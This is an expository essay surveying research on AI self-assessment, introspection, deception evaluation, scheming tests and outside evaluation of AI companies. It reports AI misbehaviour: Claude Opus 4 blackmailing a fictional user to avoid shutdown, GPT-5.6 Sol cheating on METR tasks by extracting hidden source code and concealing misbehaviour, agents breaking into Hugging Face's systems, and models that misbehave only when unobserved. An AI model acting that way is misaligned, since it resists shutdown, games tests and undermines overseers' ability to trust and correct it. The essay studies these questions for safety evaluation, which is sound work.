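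Reflection did little to restrain the models in Payne's games, but the two studies asked for different kinds of reflection. Payne mostly asked the models to rate their own abilities, while Elbaum and Panter asked for ways to calm the crisis, which is close to an instruction to calm it. Elbaum and Panter also changed the instructions for every country at once, so their result shows that a group of similarly restrained players escalates less. It doesn't show that one restrained player is safe among aggressive ones, and GPT-5.2's losses suggest that such a player may not be, at least under rules that reward aggression. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether countries achieved their other goals.

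The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. Jensen and colleagues describe a study by Touchent, which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model has a fixed strategic personality. A government that tested a model in one language could learn little about the advice its allies would get in another.

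### From role-play to real use

A model in a war game is writing what a character might do, and much of its training text about nuclear crises comes from strategists and probably novelists. It may also recognise that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues didn't control for this in their own experiments, but they point out that it could make behaviour better or worse. A model might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it has worked out that nobody will get hurt.

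A model's tendencies can matter even if it has no control over nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models may still help write the assessments and options that those humans read. The repeated advice in the benchmark is more informative about that role than Payne's games, because advising is closer to answering a question than to playing a president. Payne's games better show how a model's behaviour can change when an opponent responds or a deadline approaches. The particular models tested matter less, since developers have already released newer ones.

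The commercial experiments are closer to real use. A model that writes sales pitches for a company does almost exactly what El and Zou's models did, and if the company keeps whichever pitches sell best, it applies much the same selection. The main differences are that real customers can complain and regulators can impose fines. Some developers have also added restrictions. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election material, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

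## How well language models judge themselves

In one of Payne's nuclear games, Claude wrote that it might be overconfident. That remark was too vague to check against results, unlike a numerical estimate such as an 83 per cent chance of winning.

### Both sides expecting to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, paired ten models in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, after each one. Only one side can win, so the average estimate should be 50. It was 72.9 after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponent's case, and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7 per cent of debates, both sides finished more than 75 per cent sure of winning.

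These averages show that the models were overconfident as a group, but not which ones. A strong model that gives itself a 70 per cent chance against a weak one may be right. Prasad and Nguyen therefore also had each model debate an identical copy of itself. One copy may have the easier side of the motion or happen to argue better, but whatever raises its chances lowers the other's by the same amount. Average confidence should therefore stay at 50 per cent throughout, regardless of who wins, so the test doesn't require judging the debates. The actual average started at 64.1 per cent and rose to 75.2.

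When the researchers told the copies that their odds were even, their average confidence started at 50.0 but rose to 57.1. Most of that rise came with the rebuttals, and the final 1.3-point increase was not statistically significant. At each stage, a model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, which may have raised its confidence, though a well-calibrated debater would expect the other speech to be about as good. In another version, each copy could see the other's stated chances. This should have been a strong hint of overconfidence, because an equally capable opponent also expected to win. Confidence still rose from 63.5 to 74.2, almost as much as when the figures were private.

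The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were arguing for sides they had not chosen. The American college debaters in Meer and Van Wesep's study also overestimated their chances, at 65 per cent on average, though their predictions varied much more than the models' did. By the end of a debate, the text a model is working from includes three of its own speeches for one side, and its stated confidence may simply continue the tone of those speeches.

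But confidence also rises when models aren't competing. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents discussed questions to agree on an answer. Their confidence rose by 5.5 points when they ended up right and by 10.5 points when they ended up wrong, and the wrong ones finished nearly 90 per cent sure. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares copies of a model that discuss a problem with copies that each recheck their own work. On one set of hard questions, a Qwen model working alone was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. After discussion, the gap was only 1.4 points. Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors.

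### Knowing which tasks are too hard

A model may overestimate its chances on every task and still give lower estimates for harder ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were not generally better at estimating their success rate or at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, although Claude models did improve.

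The researchers then offered each model nine work contracts. A completed task earned a dollar and a failure cost a dollar, and the model had an even chance of being able to do each task. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 90 per cent on the tasks it can do and 70 per cent on those it can't. It will accept every contract and, on average, break even. If it learns to subtract 30 points from every estimate, it will decline the tasks it can't do and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, without getting any better at telling the two groups apart.

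By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose, although its stated estimates of success fell only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models' decisions roughly fitted their own estimates, so their poor results came mainly from inaccurate estimates. Every model kept predicting that it would succeed more than half the time.

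Each contract gave the model an outside check on its last prediction, which an agent in the middle of a long job may not get. In a third experiment, Barkan and his co-authors gave ten models software problems that could take up to 70 actions, and asked for a new estimate after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that in other long tasks, agents' average confidence fell from 77 per cent at the halfway point to 65 per cent at the end, still more than double their success rate of 31 per cent.

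Models released in 2026 differ sharply in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90 per cent confidence on one version of a test. Its average confidence in them was 98.5 per cent, but 82.9 per cent were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 such answers with an average confidence of 94.5 per cent, and 94.8 per cent were right. It did worse just below 90 per cent confidence, getting 13 of 20 answers right with confidence of about 86 per cent.

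*AgentTime* (2026) had models estimate how their finished programs would score on tests they couldn't see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated scores in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points, and estimated 86 per cent for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. The two older models gave their estimates in the same turn as the work and the two newer models gave theirs in a separate turn, which may explain some of the difference between generations.

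Few studies give people the same tests as models. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, none newer than GPT-5, with 36 people. The best model beat the human average overall, but most models scored well below people in self-awareness and in *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. Part of the metacognition score comes from a questionnaire in which models rate their own habits of thought, and the questionnaire can't show whether those ratings are true.

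### Training a model to ask for help

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tried to train six small open models to judge their own abilities better. Before attempting a maths or science question, the model had to choose whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. To check which choice was right, the researchers had the model attempt every question five times. In maths, they counted a question as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded.

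Training can change the ability the model is supposed to judge. One method trained the models to output only the correct choice. Afterwards they kept on average only a third of their ability in maths and a fifth in science, so the limits they had learned to recognise no longer applied. *Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it answers to copy, worked much better. The models reasoned about each question in writing and earned a reward if their final choice was correct. Their problem-solving ability stayed almost the same, and they usually chose better than models trained by other methods.

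Knowing the right number of questions to attempt is much easier than knowing which ones. After one of the other kinds of training, a Qwen model chose to attempt 82.4 per cent of the maths questions and could solve 81.8 per cent, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated. But only 79.0 per cent of its choices to attempt or skip a question were correct, fewer than if it had attempted everything. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct choices to 87.8 per cent, which is probably a useful but modest improvement on having no self-assessment.

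*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies a similar idea to long tasks. It trains an agent's confidence at each step to predict whether the whole task will succeed, and reports that this gives reliable early warning of failure. Both methods need training tasks with checkable results. A model trained on school mathematics may not learn to judge how likely it is to read an opponent's intentions correctly.

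### Reports about internal states

A model may predict that it will fail a chemistry question just because such questions are hard, and an outsider could make the same prediction. A model's report counts as *introspection* only if it depends on the model's internal state and an outsider could not infer the same thing from the text the model has read or written.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for introspection by changing a model's internal state directly. Lindsey recorded the numerical activity inside a Claude model when it received a request about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a representation of dust. In *concept injection*, he added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt was the same whether or not he injected anything,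 so the model couldn't infer the answer from the prompt.

When Lindsey injected the pattern for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1's network, the model detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the strength and location that worked best. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word for the concept, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. It didn't say yes any more often, so the injections probably weren't just making it more likely to agree.

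A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" did little to rule one out. If half of all trials include an injection and the model answers "no" whenever it fails, the chance of an injection after a "no" is still 44 per cent. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model replied that it detected nothing but that the ocean remained calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

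Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if he injected the representation of bread into its activity before the word appeared, the model said the word was intentional. This suggests that the model checks its earlier representations. Someone who can alter a model's internal state may therefore be able to make it claim that it intended words they inserted.

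Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the model in Lindsey's main experiment may notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

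The experiment weakens Lindsey's conclusion but does not refute it. Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so the critics had to use other models. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal state, and Singh and his co-authors accept that a model that really monitors itself might detect such a change without identifying its source.

Singh and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of some older experiments, in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Some researchers took success as a sign of introspection, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models or better. When they computed labels that had nothing to do with the meaning of the sentences, the model they tested did little better than always guessing the most common label.

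Later work on concept injection also gives mixed results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify the concept, and that an injection can make them more likely to say yes, an effect Lindsey did not find in Opus 4.1. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested whether a second model could guess equally well from the same output.

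### Predicting refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases. He then made each one in a new conversation, where the model had no record of its prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0 per cent.

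Most of the requests were easy to predict because a model nearly always refused them or nearly always answered them. On requests that a model refused 20 to 40 per cent of the time, accuracy ranged from 56 to 78 per cent. Always predicting that the model would answer those requests would have been right 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings gave some indication of when it might be wrong. It was right 98.3 per cent of the time when it gave the highest rating and about 80 per cent of the time otherwise. GPT-5.2's ratings were almost no help to users, because it was right 89.8 per cent of the time at its highest rating, barely above its overall accuracy.

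Gondil's main analysis doesn't compare the models with an outside predictor. Anyone who knows that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests could guess that a model won't explain how to make a bomb. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues made such a comparison for other kinds of behaviour. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. The first model did better, but only on simple tasks. Singh and his co-authors point out that even this advantage could come from the model internally working out its answer, without reflecting on its own state.

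### When a model rejects its own conclusion

Agolli uses the term *veto* for the rule that a model should drop any conclusion it judges unjustified when it reviews its work. He argues that this rule can make an agent worse at correcting its mistakes. The practical case for the veto is that a model that can't tell which of its warnings are misleading does better to obey them all, as a tired doctor would in the same position.

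Agolli thinks an AI agent might be able to tell whether to keep a conclusion, because the process that decides this could use an internal signal that the agent's self-assessment can't access. A 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues suggests that models contain information they can't report. On one set of questions, a simple classifier that used a model's internal activity scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answers were true scored 0.74.

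In Agolli's worked example, a reviewer warns an agent that it reached 1,000 of its conclusions by unsound reasoning. The warnings are correct for 900 of these conclusions and wrong for the other 100, which the agent reached by sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. The agent's signal is present for 95 per cent of the sound conclusions and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. The agent's self-assessment has no access to this signal and relies on another clue.

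| What the agent keeps | Sound | Unsound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Conclusions with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Conclusions with the signal that its self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The veto lowers the score from 50 to 37, although the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. Most of its correct verdicts make no difference, because 836 of them reject unsound conclusions that the agent would have dropped anyway. The veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound.

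The agent should still use its self-assessment. Suppose it has to report the conclusions it keeps, and it can check any conclusion perfectly, but each check lowers its score by 0.2. Reporting the 101 conclusions that its self-assessment disputes without checking them scores 13, while checking them first and reporting only the sound ones scores 36.8. Checking the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. Agolli concludes that an objection should lead the agent to check a conclusion, but should force the agent to drop it only if there is evidence that this improves results among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep.

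Rewarding an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can earn the reward by approving whatever conclusions it keeps. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the conclusion or the self-assessment is wrong. Agolli imagines an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although numbers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment, so it should drop the conclusion.

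Dropping a conclusion too readily can do harm. Agolli cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. But in the worked example, unsound conclusions outnumber sound ones nine to one, so an agent that relies on the signal does better than one that obeys every warning only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany a sound conclusion as an unsound one. The example makes it 19 times as likely. If the signal were present for 80 per cent of the sound conclusions and 10 per cent of the unsound ones, the agent would keep 80 sound and 90 unsound conclusions and score −10.

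A signal as good as Orgad's classifier could still help if the agent used it only when it was very strong. If the readings for sound and unsound conclusions followed two bell curves of equal width, the agent would do best by keeping about 22 sound conclusions and 12 unsound ones, for a score of about 11 instead of 50. Even that score assumes the signal works as well on conclusions that have drawn a warning, which are probably harder to judge.

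Agolli acknowledges two further gaps in the evidence. Existing studies measure whether an answer is correct, whereas the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Nobody has shown that such a signal guides a model after a credible warning while remaining hidden from the model's self-assessment. The premise that some agents can tell good warnings from bad ones is therefore possible but unproven.

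A model may also hold on to a conclusion without a sound reason. Agolli mentions research by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model becomes more confident in an answer after seeing that it gave the same answer earlier. In the group discussions, too, confidence rose more when the answer was wrong. If an agent used this confidence to decide which conclusions to keep after a warning, a deceiver could protect a false conclusion by getting the agent to repeat it.

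## How people judge AI systems and the companies that build them

A language model's account of itself is weak evidence about what it is doing, so people mostly have to judge the model by its behaviour. They also have to judge the companies that build the models. These companies know far more than outsiders do and benefit when outsiders think well of them.

### When a false answer counts as deception

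To test a tool meant to detect *strategic deception* (a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something), researchers would need examples that they could confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that hardly any such examples exist.

Some apparent deception is only habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may want to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines the same way at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably also reacting to the name out of habit.

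Role-play also makes honesty tests hard to interpret. One test casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that every document was safe, but it surrounded the lie with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The test would score this as dishonest. Yet when the researchers asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

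A prompt may also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. If Gemini treated the claim as true, calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Observers can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. They are unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals, and a model that only chats takes no other actions that they could compare with its words. Some models write out a plan to mislead before they answer, which is fairly clear evidence of deception. But Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who rely on such plans will label a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model doesn't write its plan down.

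### Two arguments that can seal themselves

Some people say that a model that behaves well is only hiding its intentions, and others say that a model that behaves badly is only reacting to an artificial test. Either explanation can be right about a particular result, but anyone who applies the same one to every result has a self-sealing framework like Angleton's, which no evidence can count against.

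Suppose that of 100 models, 30 are sound, 60 misbehave openly and 10 conceal their misconduct by misbehaving only when they expect nobody to notice. Sound and concealing models each pass a safety test 90 per cent of the time, and openly flawed ones pass 10 per cent of the time. Then 42 models pass, of which 27 are sound, 9 are concealing and 6 are openly flawed. A pass raises the chance that a model is sound from 30 to 64 per cent, and the chance that it is concealing from 10 to 21 per cent. A pass is therefore good evidence against open misconduct, but it does not help distinguish sound models from concealing ones, because both pass equally often.

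The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour (METR, 2026). METR was somewhat reassured by how visible this was, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults.

That reasoning is coherent, though it may sound like Angleton's, because a failed test would lower the chance of concealment, from 10 to about 2 per cent in the example. But METR's comfort depends on the assumption that a model with serious hidden faults would seldom show obvious ones as well. A model could hide its serious faults carefully and still let minor ones show.

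Observers need evidence that sound and concealing models would produce at different rates to tell the two apart. Suppose a review of a model's ordinary work, which the model has no reason to think anyone will check, finds misconduct in 40 per cent of concealing models and 2 per cent of sound ones. Among the sound and concealing models that passed the first test, one in four is concealing. A finding of misconduct has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability that a model is concealing from 25 to 87 per cent. One clean review lowers it only to 17 per cent, but five independent clean reviews lower it to 3 per cent. Anyone who feels no safer after five clean reviews should be able to say which of these numbers is wrong.

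The opposite argument gained support in July 2025, when Britain's AI Security Institute criticised research on whether models scheme against their developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute said many studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and compared them to 1970s research claiming that chimpanzees could use sign language. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the criticism showed that the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

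In one of the best-known tests, run by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional user's emails, learned that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. That is a fair defence of the test as a demonstration, but the test can't show how often a model would blackmail someone unprompted.

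A control condition would help here. Suppose a model that wants to avoid shutdown and a model that only follows the story's cues would both commit blackmail in 80 per cent of runs, so researchers can't tell them apart from the original result. The researchers then change the story so that blackmail can no longer prevent the shutdown. The first model now commits blackmail in 10 per cent of runs and the second in 60 per cent. If blackmail occurs in only one of ten new runs, that result is about 250 times as likely from the first model as from the second. But a model playing a character who wants to survive might behave the same way as the first, so researchers would also have to vary how believable the story is.

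Some of the evidence comes from real incidents rather than invented scenarios. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed similar incidents with its own models, notes that such evaluations favour persistence in getting around obstacles and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Even very rare behaviour will probably appear at least once in that many runs, so a single incident is poor evidence that the behaviour is common. But if agents behaved this way just as rarely in ordinary use, customers who ran them millions of times would still see it happen.

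### One model, three scores

METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
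|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those four tasks are excluded and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would have raised even the lowest estimate.

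METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it rests partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

### Companies that measure themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the next level down, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

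Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages, and it notes that its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

The February figure offers some protection against a biased rater. If the same rater had applied the same standard to both months, a habit of calling purely human work "led by Claude" would have shown up in February too. But the boundary between supervision and close direction is vague. If 90 per cent of the work was at those two levels, and the rater mistook one in five closely directed tasks for ones that Claude led, the index would show 26 when the true figure was only 10. The figures are decent evidence that Claude's role grew a lot in six months, but weak evidence of its exact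 size. People could narrow this down by rereading a random sample of the records without seeing the ratings.

Anthropic reported that its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. No one can tell which unless Anthropic also reports what share of known bad actions the monitor catches.

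The index also does not measure speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers more certain than Anthropic was that the figure was below 2.

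METR published its own assessment in November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Individual productivity differs from the progress of a whole company, but the gap between the two figures is a good reason not to use staff impressions to measure company progress.

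In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It doesn't seem to have simply found what it was looking for, since Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

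Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a real drawback of openness, but a company with commercial secrets would say the same in any case. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

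### Rivals who say they want to slow down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

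Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps on 12 September and restated them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

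Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised the same kind of access. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker form of restraint, since Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration METR found.

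Others objected to the plan or doubted the motives behind it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* questions whether China would slow down, and quotes analyst Carolina Milanesi, who pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that investors were paying partly for its reputation for safety.

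Milanesi's point is a good reason to give the essay little weight, since a sincere company and a calculating one might both have published it. As with reassurance between states, an action is more informative if a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to take it. The company let METR report, just before the share sale, that the public risk report understated the acceleration, which is somewhat better evidence than an essay. It isn't overwhelming evidence, because investors may like to hear that progress is fast.

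### Who pays the evaluators and what they can see

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees were working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors.

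| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | A report that OpenAI reviewed and could partly block |
| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings that Anthropic can't veto but can redact within narrow limits |
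| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Reports, including an account of the limits on its work |

METR relies on donations and takes no fee from the companies, though they give it free access to their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, because METR can't do this work unless the companies keep inviting it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks,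 choose who examines them.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than Altman's promise. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

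These restrictions matter because an evaluator who sees only what a company has selected is partly like the buyer who relies on the dealer's mechanic. Employees can help by telling the evaluator which documents to ask for. It also helps if the evaluator has the right to describe the restrictions publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Readers can then at least give less weight to a report that found no problems after a narrow search.

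A lawsuit is a check that a company doesn't choose. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week as the agreement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents, though it usually does so long after the event.

Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. METR's data end in late October, about six weeks after his first essay, so they can't show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.
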